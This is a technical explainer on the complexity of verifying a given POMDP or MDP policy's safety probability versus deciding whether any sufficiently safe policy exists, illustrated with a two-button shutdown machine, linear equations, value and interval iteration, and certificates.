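# Checking a fixed policy versus deciding whether any safe policy exists

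## Two questions about a policy, and a small example

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent has observed and done so far. The agent might be a robot or a control program. Its actions have uncertain effects, so even a good policy sometimes ends badly. The usual measure of a policy's safety is the probability that the agent never enters a state that counts as an accident. Suppose an operator wants that probability to be at least 99%. The operator can ask whether a particular policy meets this requirement, and whether any policy does.

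A method for checking whether one policy is safe is often far from enough to decide whether any safe policy exists. Checking one policy is usually a routine computation. Deciding whether a safe policy exists can be just as routine, take far more computation, or be impossible for any algorithm, depending on what the agent sees, how much it may remember and whether it may choose at random. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes both extremes. The time to check a candidate policy grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the policy, but no algorithm correctly decides, for every partially observed environment, whether a safe enough policy exists.

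### Environments, observations and policies

The standard model of an environment with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011), a survey for AI researchers, illustrates it with an office robot that fetches mail and coffee. When the robot tries to move to the next room, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise stays put.

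The model makes the Markov assumption that, once the present state is known, the past doesn't help predict the future. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system. If the last five states matter for what happens next, the modeller can combine them into one larger state, though this makes the model bigger.

In an MDP the agent sees the state. The office robot does not, since it cannot tell whether there is mail to collect unless it is standing in the mail room. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) covers this case. In the notation of Chakraborty and colleagues it has six parts:

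- a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions;
- transition probabilities P(s, a, s′), the chance that action a leads from state s to state s′;
- an initial state s₀;
- a finite set Z of observations, and a function O that assigns one observation to each state.

Two states with the same observation look alike to the agent. If every state has a different observation, the POMDP is an MDP, so any algorithm for POMDPs also works for MDPs, and any problem that is hard for MDPs is at least as hard for POMDPs. Because real sensors are noisy, some definitions also let the observation depend on chance. This adds no real power, since such a model can be converted into one with fixed observations with a polynomial increase in size, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) remark in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*.

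A history is the record of everything the agent has observed and done: z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁ and so on up to the latest observation. In its most general form, a policy assigns to each history either an action (a deterministic policy) or a probability distribution over actions (a randomised one). Histories can be arbitrarily long, so such a policy is in effect an infinite table, which in general can't be written down. Practical policies are simpler. A memoryless policy, which Lusena and colleagues call stationary, uses only the current observation, so a deterministic one is a list with one action per observation.

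A finite-state controller lies between those two. It has a finite set of memory nodes, one of which is the starting node, and two tables. When the controller is in node n and the agent observes z, the first table gives the action and the second gives the next node. A controller with a single node is a memoryless policy. Chakraborty and colleagues give an example with a robot on a four-by-three grid. The robot sees only the colour of its cell, several cells share each colour, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. A controller with four nodes sends the robot right three times and then shuttles it up and down between two safe cells. All three moves right succeed with probability 0.9³, or 0.729. The robot needs memory because it has to count its moves.

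Once a policy fixes every choice of action, only chance determines what happens next, and the resulting process is the induced Markov chain. With a finite-state controller, this chain is also finite, because each of its states is a pair of an environment state and a memory node.

### The two decision problems

Let Bad be the set of accident states, and let Pr(safe | σ) be the probability that the agent never enters Bad when it follows the policy σ, however long the run lasts. This probability has to meet the safety threshold α. The two questions then become decision problems, which have a yes-or-no answer for every input.

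- *The checking problem.* Input: a POMDP with its set Bad, a finite-state controller σ and a threshold α. Question: is Pr(safe | σ) ≥ α?
- *The existence problem.* Input: a POMDP with its set Bad, a class of policies and a threshold α. Question: does the class contain a policy σ with Pr(safe | σ) ≥ α?

Both questions use a non-strict threshold, where meeting α exactly is enough. With a strict threshold, the probability must exceed α, so ≥ becomes >. Chakraborty and colleagues use the strict form, while *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses the non-strict one. For most environments and thresholds, the choice doesn't affect the answer, but it can when α equals the value of the class, the highest safety probability that its policies can reach or approach.

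A checking problem takes as input a policy that can be written down, so the definition asks for a finite-state controller. The existence problem needs only a description of the class of policies ("all policies", "all memoryless policies", "all controllers with at most five nodes"), and that class may well contain policies that have no finite description.

The question of whether a safe policy exists is ambiguous unless it specifies which class of policies is allowed. Lusena and colleagues include the policy type, along with the environment, in the input to their existence problem. Bovy and colleagues do something similar for controllers by including a bound on the number of memory states. Enlarging the class cannot lower the best achievable value, so if some memoryless policy is safe enough, the answer is also yes for the class of all policies. But if no memoryless policy is safe enough,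 a policy with memory may still be. Allowing more policies makes the question harder to answer in some settings and easier in others.

Much of the literature uses rewards instead of accidents. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011), for instance, defines the checking problem as deciding, given an MDP, a policy and a number k, whether the policy's expected reward is greater than k. Safety can be expressed this way by giving the agent a reward of −1 when it first enters Bad and 0 at all other times. Its expected total reward is then minus the probability of an accident, so a safety probability of at least α is the same as an expected total reward of at least α − 1. This works only if the penalty for an accident is the same whenever it happens. Many reward models discount the future, multiplying a reward at step t by βᵗ for some β below 1, so a late accident barely lowers the total.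 Results about discounted rewards therefore need some care when applied to safety.

The length of the input also matters, because an algorithm's running time is measured as a function of it. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of listing the probabilities in tables, with each entry written as a ratio of two whole numbers in binary. An environment with n states and m actions needs about m·n² transition entries. Engineers usually list features instead (where the robot is, whether it has the mail), along with rules for how actions change them. Boutilier and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. The same problems become much harder when their difficulty is measured relative to the length of this compact description.

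### A machine with two buttons

A very small environment is enough to show how far the answer depends on the class. A machine is running and somebody has to shut it down. Internally it is in state 1 or state 2, but the display looks the same in both. It starts in state 1. There are two buttons, with these effects:

| | Button A | Button B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State 1 | moves to state 2 with probability 0.9, stays in state 1 with probability 0.1 | accident |
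| State 2 | accident | safe shutdown |

The agent must press one of the buttons at every step until the machine is off or has had its accident. If the agent could wait, waiting forever would count as perfectly safe, and the example would be useless. As a POMDP, the machine has four states: 1, 2, "accident" and "off". It never leaves the last two. It has three observations, since states 1 and 2 share the observation "running". The agent knows the whole table and that the machine starts in state 1, but it cannot see whether a press of A has worked.

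The highest achievable safety probability depends on what the policy may use:

| Class of policies | Best safety probability | Safe enough at α = 0.5? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic, memoryless | 0 | no |
| Randomised, memoryless | about 0.237 | no |
| With memory | 0.9 | yes |
| With the state visible | 1 | yes |

A deterministic memoryless policy must press the same button while the display shows "running", and either button eventually leads to an accident. Randomising helps a little, because the agent may happen to press A first and B next. An agent with memory can do this deliberately and needs only two controller nodes, one that presses A and one that presses B. The remaining risk is that A did not work. If the agent can see the state, it keeps pressing A until state 2 appears and then presses B.

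So at α = 0.5, whether this machine has a safe enough policy depends on which policies are allowed. The answer is yes for policies with memory and no for memoryless policies, even randomised ones. At α = 0.2, the answer is also yes for randomised memoryless policies. At α = 0.9, some policy with memory is safe enough only if the threshold is non-strict, because such policies can reach 0.9 but not exceed it.

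The answer to the checking problem, by contrast, does not depend on which other policies exist or which class is considered. The controller that presses A and then B has a safety probability of 0.9 in every case. Randomising raises the best result from 0 to about 0.237 for an agent without memory, but gains nothing for an agent with unlimited memory. The result for unlimited memory holds well beyond this machine. Chakraborty and colleagues cite it as a known fact for safety objectives and therefore consider only deterministic policies.

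### Classes of difficulty

Complexity theory sorts decision problems by the time or memory that an algorithm needs as the input grows. The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length n. Doubling the input makes an algorithm that takes n³ steps eight times slower, whereas adding a single symbol doubles the time of one that takes 2ⁿ steps, so it can't finish in practice on inputs of a few hundred symbols.

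NP contains the problems in which every yes answer has a short witness, an object that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Given 300 names, a program can quickly look up all 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a method for finding the names that is significantly faster than going through all the groups of 300.

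The resemblance to the two questions about policies is close. A policy can serve as the list of names. If the policies in a class are short, and checking one of them takes polynomial time, then the existence problem for that class is in NP. The argument needs both conditions. It breaks down when the policies can be too long to write out, and it needs repair when a policy contains probabilities, which may be numbers with no finite expansion. (The class ∃R, between NP and PSPACE, exists for problems of this second kind.)

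PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because an algorithm can try the possible witnesses one after another and reuse the same memory each time. Typical PSPACE questions alternate between choices and replies. For example, a question might ask whether a player has a first move such that, for every reply, there is a second move that wins. Planning problems often have this structure when chance determines the replies.

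EXP is the class of problems solvable in time exponential in a polynomial of n. It contains PSPACE because, as Lusena and colleagues explain, a polynomial amount of memory has only exponentially many possible contents, so a computation that runs longer than that must repeat itself and will never stop.

A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class translates into it efficiently, so that a fast algorithm for it would solve them all. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. For most classes, "efficiently" means in polynomial time. For P, the translation must meet a stricter limit, typically logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time translation could solve the original problem by itself. The standard NP-complete problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of conditions with three terms each, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true", and the question is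 whether some assignment of true and false meets all of them. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to 3-SAT, in that a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for all the rest. Hardness concerns the worst inputs. Programs that solve 3-SAT often do well on the instances engineers care about, and Fortnow stresses that this could remain true even if P and NP are different.

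Some problems lie outside all these classes. A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer, with no limit on time or memory. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops with "yes" whenever the answer is yes but may run forever when the answer is no. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. It is semi-decidable because we can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides it for every program. While a semi-decision procedure is still running, its user may not be able to tell whether the answer is no or the procedure just needs more time to find a yes.

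P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. We know that P ≠ EXP, so at least one of these classes must be strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Lusena and colleagues note that an EXP-hard problem certainly has no polynomial-time algorithm, while a PSPACE-hard problem only apparently has none. An NP-hard problem has none unless P = NP. The limits that undecidability and EXP-hardness place on algorithms don't depend on any unproven assumption.

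P versus NP was still open as of December 3, 2026, according to Fortnow on Computational Complexity, although AI systems had settled many old questions in complexity theory that year. Earlier, Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, had gone through the 722 mathematical manuscripts OpenAI released in October and found nothing that brought the problem closer to a solution. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. This was a major result, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. Fortnow does not expect to see P versus NP resolved in his lifetime, while Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96% and would not rule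 out a proof within weeks.

A 2026 result changes what an NP-hardness proof implies. Until October, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0. The hypothesis is false. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, and OpenAI found one independently. Any lower bound on planning time that rests on the hypothesis is therefore unsupported, though it may still be true. NP-hardness results themselves still hold, since the new running times are far above polynomial. The speedup also doesn't extend to all of NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the example of the travelling salesman problem. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables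 that the gain disappears. Nothing has become faster in practice yet. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's parameters that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into any computer's memory.

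## Checking a given policy through its Markov chain

The safety probability of a finite-state controller depends only on the Markov chain it induces. To check the controller, a program builds this chain, writes one linear equation for each state and solves the equations.

### Building the chain

The chain's states are pairs of an environment state and a memory node, because the controller can act differently in the same environment state depending on its node. Chakraborty and colleagues write γ(n, z) for the controller's action in node n after observation z, and δ(n, z) for its next node. The chain then moves from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) with probability

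P(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

For each pair of environment state and controller node, the program looks up the observation, reads the action and the next node from the controller's two tables, and copies the environment's transition probabilities for that action. The result is a Markov chain, as *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) proves. It has |S|·|N| states, where |S| is the number of environment states and |N| is the number of nodes. Each pair has at most |S| successors, because the next node is fixed, so there are at most |S|²·|N| transitions. For the robot on the four-by-three grid with its four-node controller, the chain has 48 states.

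For a randomised policy, the only change is that the program averages the actions' transition probabilities, weighting each action by the probability that the policy chooses it. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) gives this formula for memoryless policies, and it also applies at each node of a controller.

### One equation for each pair

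It is easier to calculate the probability of an accident than the probability of avoiding one forever, since every accident happens after finitely many steps. Let x(s, n) be the probability that the chain ever enters Bad from the pair (s, n). Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014), in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models*, distinguish three cases:

- x(s, n) = 1 if s is in Bad;
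- x(s, n) = 0 if no path leads from (s, n) to Bad;
- otherwise, x(s, n) is the average of x over the next pairs, weighted by their transition probabilities.

The safety probability of the controller is 1 − x(s₀, n₀), where n₀ is the starting node. The program compares this number with α.

The case x = 0 is needed because without it the equations can have many solutions. For example, once the shutdown machine is off it stays off, so averaging over its successors gives x = x, which is true of any number. To avoid this, the program first searches backwards from Bad along the transitions and sets x to 0 for every pair that the search doesn't reach. The search takes time linear in the number of transitions and depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

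After this step the solution is unique. Suppose there were two solutions, and take a pair where they differ most. Each solution's value at a pair is an average of its values at the next pairs, so the two solutions must differ by just as much at all of those, and at all the pairs after them. But some path from there leads to Bad, where both solutions equal 1, so the largest difference is zero and the solutions are the same.

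### The two buttons again

Call the nodes of the controller "press A once, then B" a and b. In node a it presses A and moves to b, where it presses B and stays. Four machine states and two nodes make eight pairs:

| Pair | What happens next | Accident probability x |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, a) | (2, b) with probability 0.9, (1, b) with probability 0.1 | 0.9·x(2, b) + 0.1·x(1, b) |
| (1, b) | accident | 1 |
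| (2, a) | accident | 1 |
| (2, b) | safe shutdown | 0 |
| (accident, a) and (accident, b) | no further change of state | 1 |
| (off, a) and (off, b) | no further change of state | 0 |

The controller starts in (1, a), so its accident probability is 0.9·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1 and its safety probability is 0.9. The pair (2, a) never occurs in a run, because the machine is always in state 1 when the controller is in node a. A program can leave out such pairs by building the chain forwards from the start, which here produces only five of the eight pairs.

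"Always A" has a single node, so the pairs are just the machine's states. Pressing A in state 2 causes an accident, so x(2) = 1. In state 1, the equation is x(1) = 0.9·x(2) + 0.1·x(1), where x(1) appears on both sides because A may leave the machine in state 1. Solving gives x(1) = 1, so the safety probability is 0. For "always B", the first press causes an accident, so x(1) = 1 and the safety probability is also 0.

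The same method works for an agent that tosses a fair coin before each press. In state 2 it has an even chance of an accident, so x(2) = 0.5. In state 1 it presses B half the time, which causes an accident at once, and otherwise presses A, so x(1) = 0.5 + 0.45·x(2) + 0.05·x(1). This gives x(1) = 29/38 and a safety probability of 9/38, or about 0.2368, slightly below the best a randomised memoryless policy can do.

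### Why hidden states do not make the check harder

The program used observations only to look up what the controller would do. Hidden state makes it harder for the agent to choose an action, but it doesn't complicate the check, because the policy is already fixed and whoever runs the check has the complete table of transitions. In the shutdown example, the agent presses B without knowing whether A worked, and the check covers both possibilities, weighting them by 0.9 and 0.1. If the agent could see the state, a controller of the same size would lead to just as many equations.

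This advantage disappears when the aim is to find a policy. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* also considers the product with the actions and next nodes left unspecified. That product is an MDP whose best policy is easy to find. However, the policy assigns an action to each pair (s, n), and the agent sees n but not s. For the shutdown machine, the best such policy is the one with safety probability 1, which the agent can't follow.

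The check depends on having the right model. If button A worked only 80% of the time, the controller's safety probability would be 0.8, but a calculation from the table above would still give 0.9.

### Reaching a goal and collecting rewards

A reach-avoid objective requires the agent to reach a set Good without entering Bad, so waiting forever no longer counts as success. Chakraborty and colleagues also support this objective. The unknown is now the probability of success, which is 1 in Good and 0 in Bad. It is also 0 at any pair from which Good cannot be reached without entering Bad. Elsewhere it is the average of its values at the next pairs, as before.

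Discounted rewards also lead to one equation for each pair, as *Sparse Stochastic Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs* (2012) sets out. If the controller takes action a in the pair (s, n) and moves to node n′, the expected reward from that pair is

V(s, n) = R(s, a) + β·Σ P(s, a, s′)·V(s′, n′),

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward and the sum runs over the next states s′. With β below 1 these equations always have exactly one solution, so the backward search is unnecessary.

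### The cost of an exact answer

The number of pairs is M = |S|·|N|. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, solves M equations in roughly M³ arithmetic operations. Doubling the number of controller nodes therefore multiplies the work by about eight.

Counting operations isn't enough to show that the check takes polynomial time, because the numbers might become too long. If a program squares a fraction a hundred times, it performs only a hundred operations, but the result has more than 2^100 digits. This doesn't happen with linear equations. By Cramer's rule, each unknown is a ratio of two determinants, which are sums of products of the coefficients. Suppose each transition probability is a ratio of two whole numbers with at most b bits. Multiplying each equation by its denominators gives coefficients of about |S|·b bits. A determinant of size M adds up at most M! products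 of M coefficients each, so it has roughly M·(|S|·b + log M) bits, which is polynomial in the length of the input. The intermediate results of the elimination are also ratios of determinants, so they stay short too, provided the program keeps its fractions in lowest terms. The comparison with α is then exact, even if the policy only just meets the threshold.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) reports tests in which an algorithm that evaluates policies by exact Gaussian elimination was viable only for small problems.

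### Logarithmic memory and parallel computation

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that evaluating a plan is complete for probabilistic logarithmic space (PL) when the model lists its states explicitly. A problem is in PL if some randomised algorithm using memory logarithmic in the input length answers yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the correct answer is yes. PL lies within polynomial time, so this is a tighter upper bound. The plans in the paper are a form of finite-state controller, with or without loops, and the result also holds under partial observability.

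Logarithmic memory is too small to list the accident probabilities of all pairs, but it can store the number of the current pair, which is enough to simulate a run of the controller. A program that simulates one run and answers yes if the run reaches the goal will answer yes with probability equal to the plan's value, and extra coin tosses can move the threshold to 1/2. This is only the intuition, since a run might never end. For plans without loops, the proof scales all transition probabilities up to whole numbers and shows that the resulting path counts can be handled with logarithmic memory.

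To show hardness, Littman and colleagues turn a randomised machine with logarithmic memory into an environment with a single action. Each state is a configuration of the machine, meaning the possible contents of its memory together with its position in the input, and there are only polynomially many configurations. The probability of reaching a goal state is then the probability that the machine answers yes, so an algorithm that evaluates plans can solve any problem in PL. The theorem concerns reaching a goal with more than a given probability, while a safety check tests whether an accident has at most a given probability. Both problems are in the same class because PL is closed under exchanging yes and no answers.

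Membership in PL implies that the check is well suited to parallel computers. With polynomially many processors, they can solve any problem in PL in time proportional to the square of log n, where n is the input size. A plan with a bounded number of steps shows why. Squaring the matrix of transition probabilities gives the probabilities for two steps, squaring again gives four, and so on, so m steps need only about log m multiplications, each of which splits into many independent sums. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, call PL highly parallelisable. Nobody has found such fast parallel algorithms for the P-complete problems, the hardest ones in P. Membership in PL doesn't make simulation a reliable way to check a policy, however, because the probability of a yes may exceed 1/2 by too little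 for any practical number of runs to reveal. For compactly described models, evaluating a controller with loops becomes PSPACE-complete.

### What a failed check returns

When a controller fails the check, a counterexample can help its designer see why. A single bad run is usually not enough, because a policy that passes can have bad runs too. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) defines a counterexample as a set of paths whose total probability exceeds what the requirement allows. For safety, each path ends when it enters Bad, and the total probability is above 1 − α.

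When the safety probability is below α, finitely many bad paths are always enough to show it. The probabilities of all the bad paths add up to more than 1 − α. If we add them one at a time, the running total gets as close to the full sum as we like, so it passes 1 − α after finitely many steps.

For "always A" with α = 0.5, the most likely accident is that A works on the first press and is fatal on the second. This path has probability 0.9, so it is a complete counterexample by itself. If α is 0.05, the total probability has to exceed 0.95, so the designer also needs the path on which A works on the second press. That path has probability 0.09 and brings the total to 0.99.

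With a strict threshold, a failing policy may have no finite counterexample. Suppose the safety probability only has to be greater than 0. "Always A" fails because its safety probability is exactly 0. Showing this requires bad paths with a total probability of 1, but the k most likely ones total only 1 − 0.1^k. Han and colleagues point out this exception. Chakraborty and colleagues, who use strict thresholds, state that a finite counterexample exists whenever a controller fails. This is true if the safety probability is below α, but may not be if the two are equal.

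To find the most probable bad paths, Han and colleagues replace each transition probability p with a length of −log p. Multiplying probabilities then corresponds to adding lengths, so the most probable path is the shortest, and standard algorithms can list further paths in order of length. Stopping as soon as the paths' total probability exceeds 1 − α gives a counterexample with as few paths as possible.

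Even the smallest counterexample may have far too many paths to read. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) discusses a small chain that goes round a loop and has a probability ε of entering a bad state on each round. If ε is 0.001 and the required safety probability is only 1%, the smallest counterexample has 4,603 paths, which differ only in their number of rounds. In a protocol for electing a leader in a computer network, Han and colleagues found that the number of paths grew double exponentially with the protocol's parameters. Ábrahám and colleagues describe a more compact alternative, the critical subsystem, which is a part of the chain in which the probability of reaching Bad is already too high. For the small chain, it is the loop and its exit. Besides helping designers, counterexamples can guide programs that search for a better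 controller.

### Iteration and rounding

Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm often handle Markov chains with millions of states. At that size, M³ is at least 10^18, so these tools usually approximate the solution. In value iteration, the program starts with x = 1 in Bad and x = 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly recalculates each state's x from the current values of its successors. After k rounds, x is the probability of an accident within k steps. The values rise towards the true solution, and the program needs a rule for when to stop.

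According to Hartmanns (2021), in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic*, tools for about a decade ended value iteration once the values had almost stopped changing. Haddad and Monmege showed in 2014 that this rule doesn't guarantee the requested accuracy. Suppose that at each step a machine has one chance in ten million of an accident, an equal chance of shutting down safely, and otherwise stays as it is. Its accident probability is 1/2. But the first round of value iteration raises the estimate from 0 to 0.0000001, so a program that stops when changes fall below one in a million would report that the machine is 99.99999% safe. If the program used relative changes instead, it would stop at an accident probability of about 0.083. Both errors make the machine look safer than it is, because value iteration approaches the accident probability from below.

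Interval iteration fixes this by also computing an upper bound. The upper values start at 1, except for pairs that cannot reach Bad, and fall towards the solution while the lower values rise. The program stops only when the two are close together. This method is sound, but it can still be slow on a chain where probability moves slowly. For the machine just described, it takes about 69 million rounds to narrow the gap to one in a million, whereas Gaussian elimination takes a single division.

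A narrow interval does not always settle whether a policy passes. The policy passes if the upper bound on its accident probability is at most 1 − α, and fails if the lower bound is above 1 − α. If 1 − α lies between the bounds, the program should continue or return "unknown". Hartmanns found no sign that PRISM, Storm or mcsta checked for this case.

Rounding can make the bounds themselves wrong. Ordinary floating-point numbers have about 16 significant digits, and the computer rounds each result to the nearest number it can represent. Following earlier work by Wimmer and colleagues, Hartmanns tested a tiny chain that reaches its target with probability 1/2 + 10^−18 and used the tools to check whether this probability was at most 1/2. The correct answer is no, but rounding removes the excess. Storm returned yes, even with a sound algorithm selected, and returned the correct answer only with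 exact fractions. If the target were an accident, Storm would have approved a policy that fails its requirement. A margin of 10^−18 hardly matters in itself, but in some models a tiny difference in one probability has a large effect on the result.

Hartmanns's remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which current processors support. The true value then always lies within the interval, though the interval may stop shrinking before it is narrow enough. For example, at α = 0.9, the controller "press A once, then B" has an accident probability of exactly 1/10, so it passes under exact arithmetic. But 1/10 has no finite binary expansion, so the upper bound ends up slightly above it and the correct response is "unknown".

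A sound algorithm can still give wrong results if the program that implements it contains an error. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, mention that the published pseudocode for another sound method, from *Sound Value Iteration* (2018), contains an error that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models. They wrote a version of interval iteration with a computer-checked proof of correctness that covers everything from the mathematics to the rounding, and it runs about as fast as existing tools.

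Another approach is to leave the solver unverified and check its answer. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops certificates for this. To prove an upper bound on the accident probability, it is enough to supply a number y between 0 and 1 for each pair, such that y is 1 in Bad and everywhere else is at least the average of y over the next pairs. Value iteration starts below these numbers and never rises above them, so the true accident probabilities can't exceed them. Checking the certificate takes one pass over the transitions, and the numbers may be rounded up a little. For "press A once, then B", a value of 0.11 at the start is acceptable and proves a safety probability of at least 0.89.

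Proving that a policy is unsafe requires an extra condition, because a claimed lower bound on the accident probability can satisfy the averaging condition and still be too high. For example, if y is 1 for the machine that is off, it equals the average over the next pairs, although no accident can follow. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a bound on each pair's distance from the target, and this bound must be finite wherever y is positive. They wrote a formally verified program that checks both kinds of certificate, and extended Storm to produce them.

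## When the agent sees the whole state

In an MDP, where the agent sees the state, finding the safest policy and checking a fixed policy both take polynomial time. Finding the safest policy is still slightly harder, and it becomes much harder if the policy has to be small.

### One action for each state is enough

A policy for an MDP may use the whole history and choose actions at random, but neither memory nor randomness improves the best achievable safety. Let x*(s) be the lowest accident probability that policies can reach or approach from state s. Outside Bad, x*(s) is the minimum over actions a of the average Σ P(s, a, s′)·x*(s′). This holds because the agent sees which state s′ it lands in, and transitions depend only on the current state and action, so the best it can do from s′ is x*(s′), whatever happened before. Picking an action at random gives a weighted average of the actions'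 results, which can't be below the smallest of them.

Now suppose a policy picks, in each state, an action that minimizes the average of x* over the next states. Under this policy, x* at each state equals that average. By the argument that justified upper bounds for a single policy, this policy's accident probability is at most x*. No policy can have an accident probability below x*, so this one is optimal. It is also deterministic and memoryless.

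The proof needs an extra step when the objective is to reach a goal. Suppose a robot can either wait or go through a door that always leads to its goal. Waiting for one step doesn't lower the best achievable chance of success, so a rule that only compares averages could make the robot wait forever. The policy has to choose a best action that also makes progress towards the goal. The result then holds for both objectives, and Junges and colleagues cite it as a classical fact.

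### A linear program for the best value

There are |A|^|S| deterministic memoryless policies, where |A| is the number of actions. With 10 actions and 100 states that is 10^100, so a program can't try them all. It can instead solve a linear program, which asks for the largest or smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Here the program maximises the sum of all x(s), subject to

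x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′)·x(s′) for every state s outside Bad and every action a,

with x = 1 in Bad and x = 0 in every state from which the agent can avoid Bad with certainty. To find the states with x = 0, the program starts with all states outside Bad and repeatedly deletes any state where every action might lead out of the remaining set.

The inequalities keep x(s) at or below the average for every action, and the maximisation raises x(s) until it equals the smallest of these averages. The solution is therefore x*, and in each state an action whose inequality holds with equality is optimal.

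For the shutdown machine with a display that shows the state, there are four inequalities:

- state 1, button A: x(1) ≤ 0.9·x(2) + 0.1·x(1);
- state 1, button B: x(1) ≤ 1;
- state 2, button A: x(2) ≤ 1;
- state 2, button B: x(2) ≤ 0.

The last inequality forces x(2) to 0, and the first then forces x(1) to 0. The lowest accident probability is 0, and the inequalities that hold with equality give the optimal policy, which presses A in state 1 and B in state 2.

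The existence problem for MDPs is in P, because the linear program has |S| unknowns and at most |S|·|A| inequalities, and general algorithms solve linear programs in time polynomial in these numbers and in the length of the coefficients. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995) warn in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that the algorithms with this guarantee run very slowly in practice. Value iteration, which now takes the smallest average over the actions in each round, is often more efficient, according to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

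Policy iteration finds a policy by repeated checking. It evaluates the current policy by solving its linear equations, switches to a better action wherever one exists, and repeats. Each round takes polynomial time, but the number of rounds may not be polynomial. Littman, Dean and Kaelbling describe Melekopoglou and Condon's family of examples, on which a version that changes one state's action per round goes through 2^(N/2−2) policies for N states. A fast check therefore doesn't guarantee a fast search, even in an MDP. The linear program avoids this problem because it doesn't go through the policies one by one.

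### What remains of the gap

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that computing an optimal policy is P-complete for costs over a finite number of steps, discounted costs and average costs. Finding an optimal policy therefore most likely can't be made very fast on parallel computers, unlike checking a fixed policy, which is in PL.

Boolean circuits show where the extra difficulty comes from. Computing the output of a circuit of AND and OR gates with given inputs is a standard P-complete problem, and it can be turned into the question of whether a safe policy exists. Each gate becomes a state, and the agent starts at the output gate. At an OR gate, the agent chooses which of the two incoming wires to follow back. At an AND gate, the wire is chosen at random, each with probability 1/2. The run ends when the agent reaches an input, safely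 if the input is true and in an accident if it is false. The agent can be safe with probability 1 exactly when the circuit outputs true, because one safe wire is enough at an OR gate, but both wires must be safe at an AND gate.

The construction needs both choice and chance. Fixing a policy removes the choices and leaves a Markov chain. Removing chance instead leaves a search for a path in a graph. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that such deterministic problems also have very fast parallel algorithms. The difference between PL and P matters little to an engineer with an ordinary computer, since both problems can be solved in polynomial time.

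### Proving that no policy is safe enough

A policy that meets the threshold is a witness for a positive answer, and anyone can check it by analyzing the Markov chain it induces. A negative answer must rule out infinitely many policies, including those with unlimited memory, but in an MDP it also has a short witness.

The shutdown machine with visible states can't illustrate this, since its best safety probability is 1 and some policy meets every threshold. Suppose instead that the machine is worn. Pressing A in state 1 now moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8, leaves it in state 1 with probability 0.1 and causes an accident with probability 0.1. The operator requires a safety probability of at least 0.9. To prove that no policy achieves this, it is enough to write down x(1) = 0.11 and x(2) = 0 and check one line for each state and button:

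| State and button | Inequality | With the numbers filled in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, A | x(1) ≤ 0.8·x(2) + 0.1·x(1) + 0.1 | 0.11 ≤ 0.111 |
| 1, B | x(1) ≤ 1 | 0.11 ≤ 1 |
| 2, A | x(2) ≤ 1 | 0 ≤ 1 |
| 2, B | x(2) ≤ 0 | 0 ≤ 0 |
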